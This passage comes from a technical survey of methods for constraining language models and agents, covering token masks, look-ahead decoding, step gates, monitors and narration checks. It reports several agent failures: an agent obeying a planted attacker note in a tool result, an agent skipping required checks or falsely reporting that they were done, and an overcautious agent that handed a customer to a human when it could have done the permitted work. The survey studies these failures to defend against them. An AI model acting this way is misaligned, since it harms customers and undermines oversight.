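Dang and colleagues point out that ordinary masking doesn't ensure that a language model will finish a valid output. The model can keep opening brackets until it reaches its token limit, and each bracket is valid because the model could in principle close them all later. The river puzzle has the same problem, because a prisoner can row back and forth forever without making an illegal crossing.

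Their remedy is a mask that takes account of how many tokens remain. The software works backwards from the accepting states to calculate from which states the text can be finished in one more token, in two, and so on. It then forbids any token that leads to a state from which the text can't be finished with the tokens left. Dang and colleagues tested this by having Llama 3.1 8B write function calls of up to 128 tokens. With 16 candidate texts running side by side, 95.4 per cent of the results in JSON, a common data format, met the constraint under ordinary masks, and all of them did under the new mask. Each token took 1.08 times as long as in unconstrained generation with ordinary masks, and 1.10 times as long with the new mask.

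In the puzzle, a limit of this kind would also prevent pointless moves. Our learner needs at least six more crossings. If the automaton permits exactly six, it has to reject "two guards east", because that move leads to a position seven crossings from the goal. Only "one guard and one prisoner east" remains. A limit of eleven crossings from the start would leave only the four shortest solutions. The mask would then ensure that each move is legal and makes progress, although the free-text reason could still be wrong.

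The guarantee also depends on the masking software. Li and colleagues gave existing tools 1,000 correct programs or queries in each of three programming languages and counted how many each tool accepted. Most tools accepted more than 99 per cent, but one rejected a third of the SQL database queries, apparently because it mishandled the short names that queries give to columns. Such an error blocks valid text. Li and colleagues also note that a tool called Syncode uses an approximation that can let invalid tokens through, which breaks the guarantee.

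A correct mask enforces a bad process model just as strictly as a good one. If a developer compiled the safety rule as the Georgia Tech instructor worded it, the language model would have to describe the same guard and prisoner going back and forth until it ran out of tokens. If the mask accounted for the token limit, it would permit no text at all.

### How masking changes the model's preferences

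Masking removes forbidden texts, but it also changes the relative probabilities of the permitted ones. Dang and colleagues show this with a model that writes three binary digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, so all eight possible strings have a probability of 1/8. If a string must contain exactly one 1, only 001, 010 and 100 are permitted. These were equally likely before the rule was applied, so each should now have a probability of 1/3.

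At the first digit, the mask permits both 0 and 1, because each can lead to a valid string. The model therefore picks each half the time. If it starts with 1, the mask forces the other two digits to be 0, so 100 has probability 1/2. If it starts with 0, it can choose either digit next, and the mask then fixes the last one, so 001 and 010 each have probability 1/4.

| String | Without a mask | Correct share | With a mask |
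|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 1/8 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 010 | 1/8 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 100 | 1/8 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The mask checks only whether a valid ending exists, not what share of the endings are valid, which is half for strings beginning with 0 and a quarter for those beginning with 1. The distortion can be much larger. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a language of five-digit strings that includes every string beginning with 1 but only one beginning with 0. That string, 00000, should have a probability of 1/17, but masking gives it 1/2.

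Ye, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models*, give an example closer to ordinary use. A customer asks for soccer shoes, but the shop has only "soccer gloves", "used shirts" and "used soccer shoes". Without the mask, the model would write "used soccer shoes" with probability 0.324 and "soccer gloves" with probability 0.06. But its most likely first word is "soccer", which it would usually follow with "shoes". The mask forbids that ending, so the model has to write "gloves" instead. This raises the probability of "soccer gloves" to 0.6, while "used soccer shoes" gets only 0.36.

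The same could happen with an explanation. If the model tends to start on an illegal plan, the mask may block that plan halfway and force the model into an ending it would rarely generate otherwise. The explanation might then be strange, even though all its steps would be valid.

### Looking ahead

To keep the model's preferences, software has to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model, left to itself, would go on to satisfy the rule:

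P(v | x, rule) ∝ P(v | x) · P(rule | x, v)

In the three-digit example, the chance of success is 1/2 after a first digit of 0 and 1/4 after a first digit of 1. Multiplying each by the model's probability of 1/2 gives 1/4 and 1/8, which become 2/3 and 1/3 after rescaling. The two strings beginning with 0 then share the 2/3 equally, so each of the three strings has a probability of 1/3.

For real text, this calculation would require adding up the probabilities of every possible continuation, and there are far too many. The simplest exact alternative is rejection sampling, in which the model writes whole texts without a mask and software discards the invalid ones. This takes 8/3 attempts on average for the three-digit strings, but would take a million if only one text in a million were valid.

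Ye and colleagues' method generates a text with a mask, then accepts or rejects it at random. The probability of acceptance is the product of the total probabilities that the model assigned to permitted tokens at each step. For 001 and 010, the mask excludes half the probability once, so each has a 1/2 chance of acceptance. For 100 it does so twice, so the chance is 1/4. Multiplying each string's chance of acceptance by its probability of being generated with the mask gives 1/8 for all three, which removes the bias.

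The average number of attempts in this example is 8/3, the same as for rejection sampling, but here even the rejected texts are valid. The method can therefore stop after a set number of attempts, generate a new batch and choose from it according to the same weights. The result is then valid but slightly biased.

*Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, by Zhang, Kung and colleagues, describes a different approach called Ctrl-G. It trains a hidden Markov model to imitate the language model. A hidden Markov model moves between a fixed number of hidden states and produces one token in each. It is so much simpler than the language model that a program can calculate its exact chance of satisfying an automaton's rule. Ctrl-G uses that chance as an estimate of the language model's chance of satisfying the same rule.

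Zhang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with sentences that must end with "in the park". A system that only masked tokens produced incoherent text containing "silhouette of suspected" and then added the required phrase. Ctrl-G produced "A man and a woman are walking in the park". In a test that required several given words in each sentence, all of Ctrl-G's outputs contained them.

The calculation takes time proportional to nmh², where n is the number of tokens in the text, m is the number of transitions in the automaton and h is the number of hidden states. Zhang and colleagues used 32,768 hidden states in that test, so h² was over a billion. Dang and colleagues have since adapted the approach to graphics processors and nondeterministic automata. Their look-ahead still made generation 3 to 10 times slower than it was without constraints, depending on the number of hidden states.

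Özgü and colleagues found a way to estimate the chance of success with less computation. Software that enforces a grammar already tracks its position in the grammar. They had a language model write 1,000 texts without a mask, recorded this position at every token and noted which texts were valid. They then trained a small statistical model to predict from the position and the next token whether a text would be valid. Training took at most five minutes per grammar.

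On 14 grammars for logical formulas, their simplest full version produced, on average, less than a quarter of the distortion that masking did, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same. It took 2.5 seconds per text, compared with 3.0 for ordinary masking, probably because its texts were shorter. A method that corrects itself by repeated sampling took 16.6 seconds, and on a full SQL grammar it took 84 minutes to produce one query. On SQL, the new method did better than masking for three of four test queries and worse for the other.

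These corrections preserve the model's preferences, good or bad. If the model tends to justify a legal crossing with a false claim about the boat, and the reason is free text, a perfect correction will preserve that tendency.

### Paths that exist in a knowledge graph

A mask can enforce facts as well as formats if the formal language contains only statements from a trusted source. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, did this with a knowledge graph, a database of facts in the form "Alice, married to, Bob". A chain of such facts is a path. Their system answers a question in four stages:

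1. Software finds the things that the question mentions and collects every path of up to two facts from them.
2. It writes the paths as token sequences and stores them in a prefix tree, in which sequences with the same beginning share a branch.
3. A small language model, trained for this task, generates ten paths. At each token, the mask permits only the branches of the tree. After each path, the mask is switched off, and the model suggests an answer.
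4. A larger language model reads the paths and suggestions and writes the final answer.

The process-model equivalent would be a mask that permits only valid traces. Luo and colleagues' mask guarantees that every generated path exists in the graph, and when they checked the paths behind correct answers, all of them existed there. Without the mask, the share fell to 48.1 per cent on the harder of two question sets, although the proportion of correct answers hardly changed. In one case, the unmasked model correctly answered "Mobile, Alabama" after generating a path that gave a football player's birthplace as Tampa, an error that a test of final answers alone would have missed.

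The mask guarantees only that the path exists in the graph. Even with real paths, the system found at least one correct answer for only about 92 per cent of the easier questions and 76 per cent of the harder ones. A real path can also be a poor reason for an answer. Asked to name a historian's wife, the system followed a path from the historian to his child and then to the child's other parent. The answer was right, but two people can have a child without being married. The mask ensured that both facts were in the graph but had no rule about what could be inferred from them.

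### Inferences that a proof tool allows

A mask can also restrict a model to valid inferences if an outside program decides which statements are permitted. *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) presents such a system, LogicGuide. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) groups LogicGuide with a system that forces a model's proofs to use given reference material.

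LogicGuide alternates between free text and marked blocks. The language model first translates the problem's assumptions and its question into formal logic, and the mask ensures that the translation is grammatical. When the model opens a block for an inference, a proof tool lists every conclusion that follows in one step from the assumptions and earlier conclusions. The mask permits only those conclusions. The model picks one and then restates it in ordinary English, without a mask.

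The same design would also work for a guard condition that depends on data. A program could store the head counts or the insurance records, work out the permitted steps after each choice, and pass them to the mask.

Poesia and colleagues' method guarantees that each inference follows from the formal assumptions, but not that those assumptions match the original problem. When they didn't match, the model was usually unable to reach a conclusion. Models using LogicGuide formally derived a wrong answer in only 1.6 per cent of solutions, mostly because they had left out a "not". They could also make a series of valid inferences without reaching the goal.

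One test had 60 problems about whether an action on a shared calendar was permitted, required or forbidden. With LogicGuide, GPT-3's score rose from 61.6 to 80.0 per cent, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's rose from 66.7 to 78.3 per cent. These models are old, so their gains are a poor guide to what current models would achieve. The guarantee doesn't depend on the model.

The guarantee did not cover the free text. In one problem, GPT-3.5 Turbo was asked whether Sam was luminous. One assumption was that Sam was a snake, and the model correctly derived in a masked block that Sam was also a sheep. In the free text that followed, it wrote that this was a contradiction and gave up on the problem.

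## Letting software decide which step comes next

Token masks are poorly suited to conditions that depend on data outside the text, such as an account balance or the position of the boat. Step gating is better suited to these conditions because software outside the language model records the current state and decides whether a proposed step may go ahead. The model can write freely between steps.

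### The step-gating loop

A typical gate works like this:

1. The software stores the current state and the values of the variables.
2. The language model proposes a step, usually as a tool call with details such as a booking number.
3. The software looks for a matching transition from the current state and tests its guard condition on the stored values.
4. If the condition is true, the software performs the step, records the result and moves to the next state.
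5. If the condition is false, the software changes nothing and returns the reason. The model can then propose another step.

Suppose the model proposes that our river-puzzle learner send one guard back alone. The software calculates from the stored head counts that the other guard would be outnumbered in the west, so it rejects the move and returns the reason. The model then proposes sending one of each, which the software accepts.

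Researchers have mostly built software gates for agents that change bookings, orders or files. But an explanation also depends on which step is available, so a tutoring system could have software approve the step before the model explains it.

A gate also gives the model a better chance to recover than a mask, which can force an odd ending. The gate rejects the whole step and returns a reason, so the model can revise its plan.

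### Early state machines for language models

The first systems of this kind used states mainly to change the model's instructions. *StateFlow* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a state machine for answering questions from a database. The software listed the tables, then prompted the model to inspect them, write a query and verify the result. The software chose most transitions by simple text matching. It moved to an error state with its own instructions if a command returned an error, and to verification, where the model judged its own answer, if a query ran successfully.

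GPT-3.5 succeeded on 51 per cent of 1,034 database questions with an ordinary ReAct prompt and on 64 per cent with the state machine. A ReAct prompt rewritten to follow a similar workflow reached 58 per cent, so a better description of the procedure could account for about half the gain. GPT-4 scored 60 per cent with the original prompt, 58 per cent with the rewritten one and 69 per cent with the state machine. With GPT-3.5, the state machine also cost about a fifth as much as the ReAct prompt, mainly because each state needed just a short instruction.

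These transitions tested whether a command had run, which is weak evidence that it was the right command, because a query that reads the wrong column can still run without error.

In *Procedural Adherence and Interpretability Through Neuro-Symbolic Generative Agents*, Rothkopf, Zeng and Santolucito (2025) enforced more demanding rules in interactive adventure stories. A developer wrote the rules in temporal logic, a notation for stating what must happen before, after or until something else. One rule let the player enter a cave only after visiting a town and a market. A program then turned the rules into an automaton that always obeys them, or reported that the rules conflicted and no such automaton existed.

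On each turn, a language model read the previous passage and answered questions such as whether the player was in a market. The automaton used the answers to select an instruction, such as one to take the player to a cave, and GPT-4 wrote the next passage.

The researchers played 75 games of 20 turns under each of four sets of rules. With the automaton, 96 to 99 per cent of games followed every rule. Without it, GPT-4 followed every rule in 87 to 89 per cent of games when the rules concerned only places and their order, but in about 15 per cent when it also had to count the player's safe choices, which an automaton does easily.

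The automaton's instructions always followed the rules, given the answers it received. The nine failures in its 300 games came from the text, for example when GPT-4 set a passage in a cave too early. But the automaton also depended on a language model to report what had happened in the story. If the model wrongly reported a visit to the market, the automaton could send the player to the cave too soon.

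An automaton also makes it possible to compute reasons. Rothkopf and colleagues describe a developer who wonders why a player has never reached a cave. A separate program can analyse the automaton and the record of the game to find the cause, which is that the player has never been in a market, without relying on a guess from the language model.

*SHERPA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general framework in which a state can contain a smaller state machine, much as a TMK task contains subtasks. A guard condition can be a logical expression or the result of another program, including a language model. If several transitions are available, either a fixed rule or the language model chooses between them. If there is only one, the software takes it without calling the model.

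One of their machines answers questions about the objects in a scene, such as how many metal objects would remain if the spheres were removed. The language model identifies this as a counting question and lists the relevant objects, which ordinary code then counts. This keeps the model from miscounting the objects, though it may still list the wrong ones.

Chen and colleagues tested five models on each of three tasks, and the state machines improved the results in 12 of the 15 cases. The machines helped the smaller GPT and Qwen models on every task, but the larger ones in only three of six comparisons. GPT-4o did slightly worse with them at writing code and answering questions. The researchers had refined the machines using smaller models, so the design may have favoured those models.

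### A skipped check in Soteria

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) combines a gate with a plan that software has already verified. A language model writes the plan as a guarded state machine, and a verification program checks whether every path through it obeys the organisation's rules. If a path breaks a rule, the model receives the error and revises the plan. A second check runs while the agent carries out the task.

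In the example run, a customer asks an airline to cancel reservation RES123. Under a simplified version of the airline's policy, the agent must check that the customer hasn't already flown any of the flights, and it may cancel only within 24 hours of booking.

| State | What the language model tries | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Look up | Retrieve the reservation | Runs the call and stores the reservation |
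| Check flown | Cancel the reservation | Blocks the call and returns an error listing the available actions |
| Check flown | Check for flown flights | Runs the call and records that there are none |
| Check age | Calculate the time since booking | Runs the call and stores the answer, 12 hours |
| Check rules | Nothing | Finds that 12 is within the limit of 24 and moves on |
| Cancel | Cancel the reservation | Runs the call |
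| Done | Any further call | Ignores the call |

The two attempts to cancel are identical, but the software blocks one and permits the other because the recorded state changed between them. Since the customer hadn't flown, the blocked call would have produced the same final booking record.

This run uses a strict mode that permits only the steps in the plan. If the customer asked about another reservation halfway through, the strict mode would block the lookup, even though it is harmless. He and colleagues therefore offer a looser mode, which shows the agent the plan as a guide and permits any call that doesn't break a rule. In this mode, the agent that tried to cancel too early would receive the message "No-Flown must precede Cancel-Resv on the same reservation. Call No-Flown first."

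The researchers used the looser mode to test four language models on 207 tasks involving airline and retail customer service, files and documents. Soteria's agents never broke a formal rule, while agents with no safeguards, a language model as judge, or simpler rule monitors broke some. However, this result was largely expected by design, because Soteria's monitor blocked any call that would break the rules used for scoring.

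The number of successful tasks is more informative. With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria completed 90.4 per cent of the retail tasks without a violation, compared with 46.5 per cent for the best alternative. He and colleagues attribute most of the unguarded agent's failures to excessive caution. In one case, it looked up everything it needed to exchange an item and then transferred the customer to a human. When a task required a change, the unguarded agent made it only 57 per cent of the time, while the agent with a plan always did. In these tasks, the plan seems to have helped more by showing the agent what to do than by preventing it from doing something wrong.

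The gains were smaller in other tests. Opus completed 30 per cent of the file and document tasks without safeguards and only 19 per cent with Soteria, although more than half of the unguarded successes involved a violation. The researchers also repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini and fewer planning attempts. Soteria averaged 50.8 per cent and one of the rule monitors averaged 48.0 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

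### Testing guard conditions on the true state

A gate can perform every calculation correctly and still approve an illegal step if it uses the wrong data. Suppose the software takes our learner's position from a language model's summary, and the summary mistakenly puts all three guards in the west. According to this summary, sending one guard back would leave equal numbers of guards and prisoners on each bank, so the software approves the move. Only two guards are actually in the west, so the one who stays behind would be outnumbered.

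A guarantee therefore requires software to test guard conditions on the true state. A puzzle tutor could get that state by reading the position from the program in which the learner moves the pieces, instead of inferring it from the question.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to customer service. In its example, a customer wants to exchange an item, and one of the agent's tools returns text containing a note from an attacker. In the note, the attacker falsely claims that the customer has approved the exchange and tells the agent to charge the price difference to the attacker's gift card. Without a gate, the agent makes the charge.

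LEANGUARD checks the call against a fresh copy of the relevant database records and its own log of earlier events, and doesn't treat the note, or anything else the agent writes, as evidence. The gift card isn't on the customer's account and the customer hasn't confirmed the exchange, so LEANGUARD refuses the call and returns both reasons. The agent then asks the customer, who confirms on a separate, trusted screen, and LEANGUARD permits the corrected call.

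A confirmation covers one exact action, and the agent can use it only once. If the customer approves a 20-dollar charge, the agent can't use that approval for a 200-dollar charge or for a second payment. LEANGUARD also logs each approved call before running it. If the connection fails and nobody knows whether a payment went through, the log prevents the agent from simply paying again.

The rule for approving a call is:

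allow ⇔ (at least one permission applies) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no prohibition applies) ∧ (every test ran without error)

If a rule requires that an order has not been cancelled, but the database has no status for the order, LEANGUARD treats the missing status as an error and blocks the call. A program that only checked for a cancellation might find none and approve the call.

Sankar and colleagues wrote the rules in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. They proved that the program approves a call only if the call satisfies the formal policy. This guarantee holds only if the database records are accurate and every important call goes through the program. It covers only calls, so the agent could still describe a permitted step wrongly.

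The researchers tested five Qwen models on 278 simulated customer-service tasks. In 1,390 runs without a gate, agents made at least 33 changes that the policy prohibited. With the LEANGUARD gate, they made none. Two versions of the gate stopped a total of 1,702 calls, including 411 that the agents made too early or in the wrong order. Most of these came before the agent had verified the customer's identity or read the relevant record.

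One version of the gate told the agent only that the call had not run, while the other also gave the reason and a hint:

| | No gate | Refusal only | Refusal with reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Refusals followed by the same refused call | – | 30% | 22% |
| Refused actions that the agent later carried out properly | – | 5.5% | 9.1% |

Giving agents reasons for refusals helped them correct themselves, but they still recovered from fewer than one in ten refusals. The difference in completed tasks between agents with no gate and agents given reasons for refusals could be due to chance.

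Software can sometimes supply the correction as well. Sankar and colleagues later replayed 252 calls that LEANGUARD had refused because of details such as the payment method. For 88 of them, a search program found a similar call and proved that the policy permitted it, typically in two milliseconds. Most of these corrections sent a refund to the original payment method. The agents didn't receive the corrections during the experiment, so the effect on completed tasks is unknown.

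The customer confirmations were a weak point in the experiment. There were no real customers, so another language model read the conversation and decided what the simulated customer had approved. Some of these records were wrong, including one that ignored the customer's spending limit. In those cases, the gate checked its conditions correctly but used false evidence. Lean's proofs don't cover the step that turns a conversation into a record of consent.

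A gate must also allow the actions that ordinary tasks require. In a separate test, LEANGUARD reduced the success rate of malicious instructions given directly to the agent from 57.9 to 5.9 per cent. But it also reduced success on ordinary tasks from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent, mostly because the researchers had given the agents no permission to change records. Agents completed about 75 per cent of ordinary telecom tasks, which rarely required such changes, with or without the gate.

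### Recording the position when a model judges the conditions

Some conditions have no database record that software could test. A telecom agent may need to know whether a customer has understood an instruction, or whether restarting the phone solved the problem.

*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) uses a second language model for these judgments. Ordinary code stores the agent's position in a graph of the procedure. Before the agent replies to the customer, the second model reads the conversation and tool results, follows the graph to the first incomplete step, and tells the agent what to do next. It accepts facts about eligibility only from tool results but takes the customer's choices and consent from their messages.

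PolicyGuide is a soft constraint. If the agent tries to change a record without authorisation, the software blocks the first attempt and sends new guidance, but if the agent ignores this and immediately tries again, the call goes through. The second model can also misjudge a condition.

Kang and colleagues tested PolicyGuide with GPT-5.4 and counted a task as solved only if the agent succeeded in all four attempts. The share of tasks solved, averaged over airline, retail and telecom, rose from 42 to 62 per cent. Most of the increase came from telecom, where the share rose from 19 to 61 per cent. The small gain in retail could be due to chance.

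The researchers also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. These are the results for tasks that required a permitted change, such as modifying an order:

| What the agent had | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| The written policy | 19% | 56% | 5% |
| The written policy and the graph, both in its prompt | 15% | 31% | 5% |
| Guidance from a second model using the written policy | 19% | 56% | 5% |
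| Guidance from a second model using the graph and a stored position | 35% | 69% | 68% |

Adding the graph to the agent's prompt didn't help in any of the three domains, and it made the retail results considerably worse. The agent benefited only when another model followed the graph and software tracked the position in it. The retail and telecom columns cover only 36 and 19 tasks, but the telecom difference is very large. These results are stronger evidence for tracking a procedure than Ivy's evaluation, because the researchers compared the same graph with and without tracking.

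Telecom procedures probably benefited most because they involve long sequences of diagnosis, instruction and verification, often with no change to the company's records along the way. A check that runs only when the agent tries to change a record would miss errors in the earlier steps. To detect such errors, two of the researchers independently worked out the required order of events, then reconciled their rules. With PolicyGuide, 56.2 per cent of 160 telecom runs reached the right result and followed the whole required order, compared with 17.5 per cent of unguided runs and 13.1 per cent of runs with a check just before each change.

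### Giving the agent one instruction at a time

Schabert and Peters tested a simpler way to control a procedure, hiding later steps until the agent reports that it has finished the current one. They ran 15,475 trials across 13 of the business domains in SOP-Bench, using one small language model (Ministral 3 8B) and three much larger ones (DeepSeek V3.2, GLM 5 and Kimi K2.5).

In one condition, the agent received the complete standard operating procedure in its prompt. In the other, it called a tool that returned one instruction at a time. The agent carried out each instruction and submitted a structured report of what it had done before receiving the next one. The wording of the procedure was the same in both conditions.

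The researchers had already rewritten the procedures to name the exact tools, specify decision thresholds, and distinguish requirements from recommendations with words such as "MUST" and "SHOULD". In a preliminary study with DeepSeek, this rewriting raised the share of correct answers from 61 to 83 per cent. But the share of correct answers that DeepSeek reached without following the procedure also rose, from 0.3 to 5.1 per cent, apparently because the clearer rules made it easier to infer the answer without calling the tools.

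Schabert and Peters counted an agent as following the procedure if it called at least half the expected tools. They called a correct answer "grounded" if the agent had also met this standard. The main results leave out one of the 13 domains because its many branches made the standard unreliable.

| Model | Followed the procedure, full prompt → one step at a time | Grounded accuracy, full prompt → one step at a time | Change in raw accuracy |
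|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% → 95% | 61.0% → 67.5% | +2.3 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% → 97% | 78.6% → 79.0% | −2.5 points |
| GLM 5 | 92% → 99% | 84.8% → 82.0% | −4.7 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% → 99% | 85.5% → 83.8% | −3.8 points |

Correct answers reached without following the procedure fell from 2.1–4.5 per cent of all trials to 0.2–0.3 per cent. The business-verification tasks show that giving a model one step at a time can improve compliance while reducing the number of correct answers. With the full prompt, Kimi answered 71 of 90 tasks correctly, but it skipped required checks in 34 of those. When it received one step at a time, it answered 54 correctly and bypassed the checks in none of them. The number of correct answers reached with the required checks therefore rose from 37 to 54.

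The same distinction explains most of Ministral's 6.5-point gain in grounded accuracy. Only 2.3 points came from additional correct answers, which could be due to chance. The other 4.2 points came from having fewer answers that were correct but didn't follow the procedure. This is a real improvement for an organisation that needs evidence of each check, but the model hadn't become much better at finding the right answer.

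With step-by-step delivery, the larger models also tended to use fewer different sequences of tools. For dangerous goods, GLM's agents used six sequences with the full prompt and only one with step-by-step delivery. Ministral followed the procedures more often with step-by-step delivery, but it used more distinct sequences.

The measure of compliance is generous, since an agent could call half the expected tools, in the wrong order and with the wrong details, ignore their results, and still count as following the procedure. When the researchers required every expected tool, step-by-step delivery lowered compliance for two models instead of raising it, from 87 to 84 per cent for GLM and from 89 to 83 per cent for Kimi.

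This stricter measure isn't clearly better, because SOP-Bench doesn't list the tools each task requires. The researchers could infer a list from successful runs, but it favored whichever method produced those runs, the full prompt or step-by-step delivery, by a similar amount. The reduction in ungrounded answers held for Ministral under every definition they tried, but for the larger models it depended on the definition.

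Part of the improvement also follows from the design, because an agent that can't see the next step until it reports on the current one has less opportunity to skip ahead to an answer. But the software doesn't test whether the report is true, so an agent that reports checking a company's licence without calling the licence tool can still receive the next instruction. A stricter system could look for the licence check in its own log of tool calls before moving on.

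The effect varied greatly between procedures. Averaged over the four models, grounded accuracy rose by 39.8 points for detecting fake web traffic, where agents had often ignored the full procedure. It fell by 21.6 points for classifying videos and by 14.0 points for one version of a task about abuse of referral schemes. These last two procedures branch, so the right action may depend on options the agent can't yet see. Schabert and Peters suggest having the software choose the next branch from the tool results, as the gates described above can do.

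The experiment doesn't show which part of step-by-step delivery caused the improvements. The agents received shorter instructions, couldn't look ahead, and got some extra guidance, such as on empty tool results. Testing a system that delivered short instructions but let agents request any step would help separate these effects. Before the main experiment, the researchers also used records from step-by-step trials to correct the procedures, but they didn't do the same for the full prompt. They made these corrections using the same tasks as in the main experiment. This may have favoured step-by-step delivery.

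Giving the model one step at a time cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much as giving it the full prompt and took 2.2 to 2.8 times as long. Most of the extra cost came from resending the growing conversation at every step. The researchers didn't use prompt caching, which would have reduced the difference substantially by letting the provider reuse its processing of earlier text.

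## Whether the text says what the permitted steps say

Even when the software approves the right step, the language model can describe it wrongly, so another part of the system has to compare the text with the permitted trace.

### Ivy's answers and its models

Dass and colleagues print some of Ivy's answers beside the process models behind them, so a reader can make this comparison by hand. One question came from a lesson on analogical reasoning, which means solving a new problem by adapting the solution to an old one. The learner wanted to know the requirements for "mapping", which matches the structure of one problem to the other. The relevant process model, MapStructuresMechanism, works like this:

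- It has two inputs, the new problem (`tp`) and the old case (`sc`).
- In its start state, it runs an operation called ValidateMapping, which evidently sets a true-or-false variable called `tmpOK`.
- If `tmpOK` is true, the machine moves to its success state and copies the value to its output, `ok`. If `tmpOK` is false, the machine moves to its failure state.

According to Ivy's final answer, mapping "requires three inputs (tp, sc, and tmpOK)", but `tmpOK` is the result of the check. A learner who believed this would think they must know whether a mapping works before testing it. The question was about requirements, so this error is in the most important part of the answer.

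The answer ends with the claim that the approach "guarantees that the mapping process is both thorough and logically consistent". Nothing in the printed model supports this. The machine makes a single yes-or-no check, and the printed entries don't describe how the check works.

The draft from Ivy's synthesis stage already wrongly listed `tmpOK` as an input, but with a note that it indicates whether the initial check succeeded. The tidying stage removed the note, kept the error and added the guarantee. A program could catch the extra input by comparing the answer with the model's list of inputs, but the guarantee is harder to catch because it doesn't refer to any particular step or field.

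Ivy's answer about returning a guard has a similar mismatch. It includes advice to "reconsider the passenger choice" if the first safety check fails, but ReturnGuardMechanism has only a failure branch and no transition for choosing again. Another printed version of the answer includes both an instruction to revise the passengers and a statement that any violated condition leads to failure. The advice is sensible, since a learner can always try another boatload, but it came from the language model.

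The answer may also omit a condition. The machine moves from RG_S2, where the guard disembarks, to SafeConfig only if the positions S₂ and S₃ are both safe. The first version of the answer requires S₀, S₁ and S₂ to be safe but omits S₃, and still concludes that the sequence achieves SafeConfig.

Suppose the learner has made seven crossings. Two prisoners are on the east bank, and three guards and a prisoner are on the west bank with the boat. If one guard rows back, there are no guards on the east bank until the boat lands, so S₀, S₁ and S₂ are safe. When the guard steps out, the two prisoners there outnumber the guard. The machine would reject this move at the last transition, but a learner who followed the answer literally would make it.

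This assumes that Sᵢ is the position when the machine enters state i, which Dass and colleagues don't specify. If Sᵢ is instead the position after that state's operation, the check on S₂ covers the landing and the answer is complete. A program couldn't test the answer until someone defined Sᵢ.

### Formalising, deciding and narrating

Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, divide the work of a language model and a solver into three stages:

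1. **Formalising:** the language model translates the user's question into a logical formula.
2. **Deciding:** the solver tests the formula and returns the result with a certificate, which is evidence that a separate program can check.
3. **Narrating:** the language model turns the result into an answer for the user.

The certificate covers only the deciding stage. It doesn't show that the formula matches the user's question or that the final answer matches the solver's result. According to Huang and Deng, earlier researchers studied formalising and deciding but mostly assumed that the narration would be correct.

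They then work out what a monitor has to compare to catch a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question. Suppose software has determined that the guard may not row back alone. An answer can restate this result and draw a conclusion from it, and either part can be wrong:

| Answer | Restated result matches the real one | Conclusion fits the restated result | Conclusion matches the real result |
|---|---|---|---|
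| "That move fails the safety check, so don't make it." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "That move fails the safety check, but you can make it." | Yes | No | No |
| "That move passes the safety check, so you can make it." | No | Yes | No |

Only the comparison in the last column catches both wrong answers. Huang and Deng prove that a monitor must compare the stated conclusion with the verified one to catch every wrong conclusion without rejecting correct ones. The first two answers restate the same result, so a monitor that checks only the restated result must accept both or reject both.

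To make this comparison, software has to compute the verified conclusion. It can then also put that conclusion in the answer, in place of what the language model wrote. Huang and Deng therefore recommend having software insert the answer directly whenever it follows from the solver's result.

That would work for "Can the guard go back alone?", but only partly for a request to explain the crossing. Software can compute the permitted boatload and the new head counts and look up the recorded goal, but it can't compute the one correct way to explain them, because many explanations would be correct.

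Huang and Deng also tested how well five open models, with 8 to 20 billion parameters, reported solver results. Under neutral conditions, four of them never reversed a conclusion, and the fifth, Llama 3.1 8B, reversed it in 4 of 240 cases. Misleading text elsewhere in the input can make models contradict a verified result. Warning them about it in the prompt reduces these contradictions but doesn't eliminate them.

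The near-perfect neutral results are encouraging, especially for such small models, but they don't show whether the explanations were correct. Each answer had to end with two labelled lines, one for the solver's result and one for the conclusion, and the scoring program read only those lines.

### Narrating a solver's proof

In *Explaining Hitori Puzzles*, Pacheco, Somenzi and colleagues (2025) did rate the explanations. In Hitori, the player shades squares in a grid of numbers. No unshaded number may repeat in a row or column, shaded squares may not share an edge, and the unshaded squares must form one connected region.

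A solver called Z3 can prove that a puzzle has only one solution, but its proof for one five-by-five puzzle was 82,438 characters long. The researchers therefore had it prove one square at a time, starting with the shortest proofs. Each proven square could then simplify later proofs. These smaller proofs averaged 159 characters for the same puzzle. A language model translated them into English, and software drew pictures for steps that depended on the connection rule.

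The researchers had DeepSeek R1 explain 275 proof steps, five from each of 55 puzzles. The prompt included the proof, the meaning of each logical clause, the state of the board and three worked examples. The researchers then rated explanations from 1 to 5. The ranges below cover two versions of the prompt, one with the full history of the board and one with only the relevant squares.

| Statement rated | Trivial steps | Complex steps |
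|---|---|---|
| The explanation is correct | 2.96–3.34 | 4.40–4.48 |
| It contains false assertions (lower is better) | 2.40–2.52 | 1.42–1.64 |
| It is clear and helpful | 4.24–4.30 | 4.34 |
| It is reasonably short | 3.82–4.22 | 3.12–3.28 |

The explanations of trivial steps were much less correct than the others but almost as clear, so clarity would have been a poor guide to which explanations to trust.

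Easier steps got worse explanations. Pacheco and colleagues suggest that this happened because the model was "overthinking" short proofs and because the worked examples looked more like the complex steps. A short proof also gives the language model less to put into words. For a square between two 3s, the solver's whole proof is one line stating that the square is unshaded, so the language model has to explain the rule behind it.

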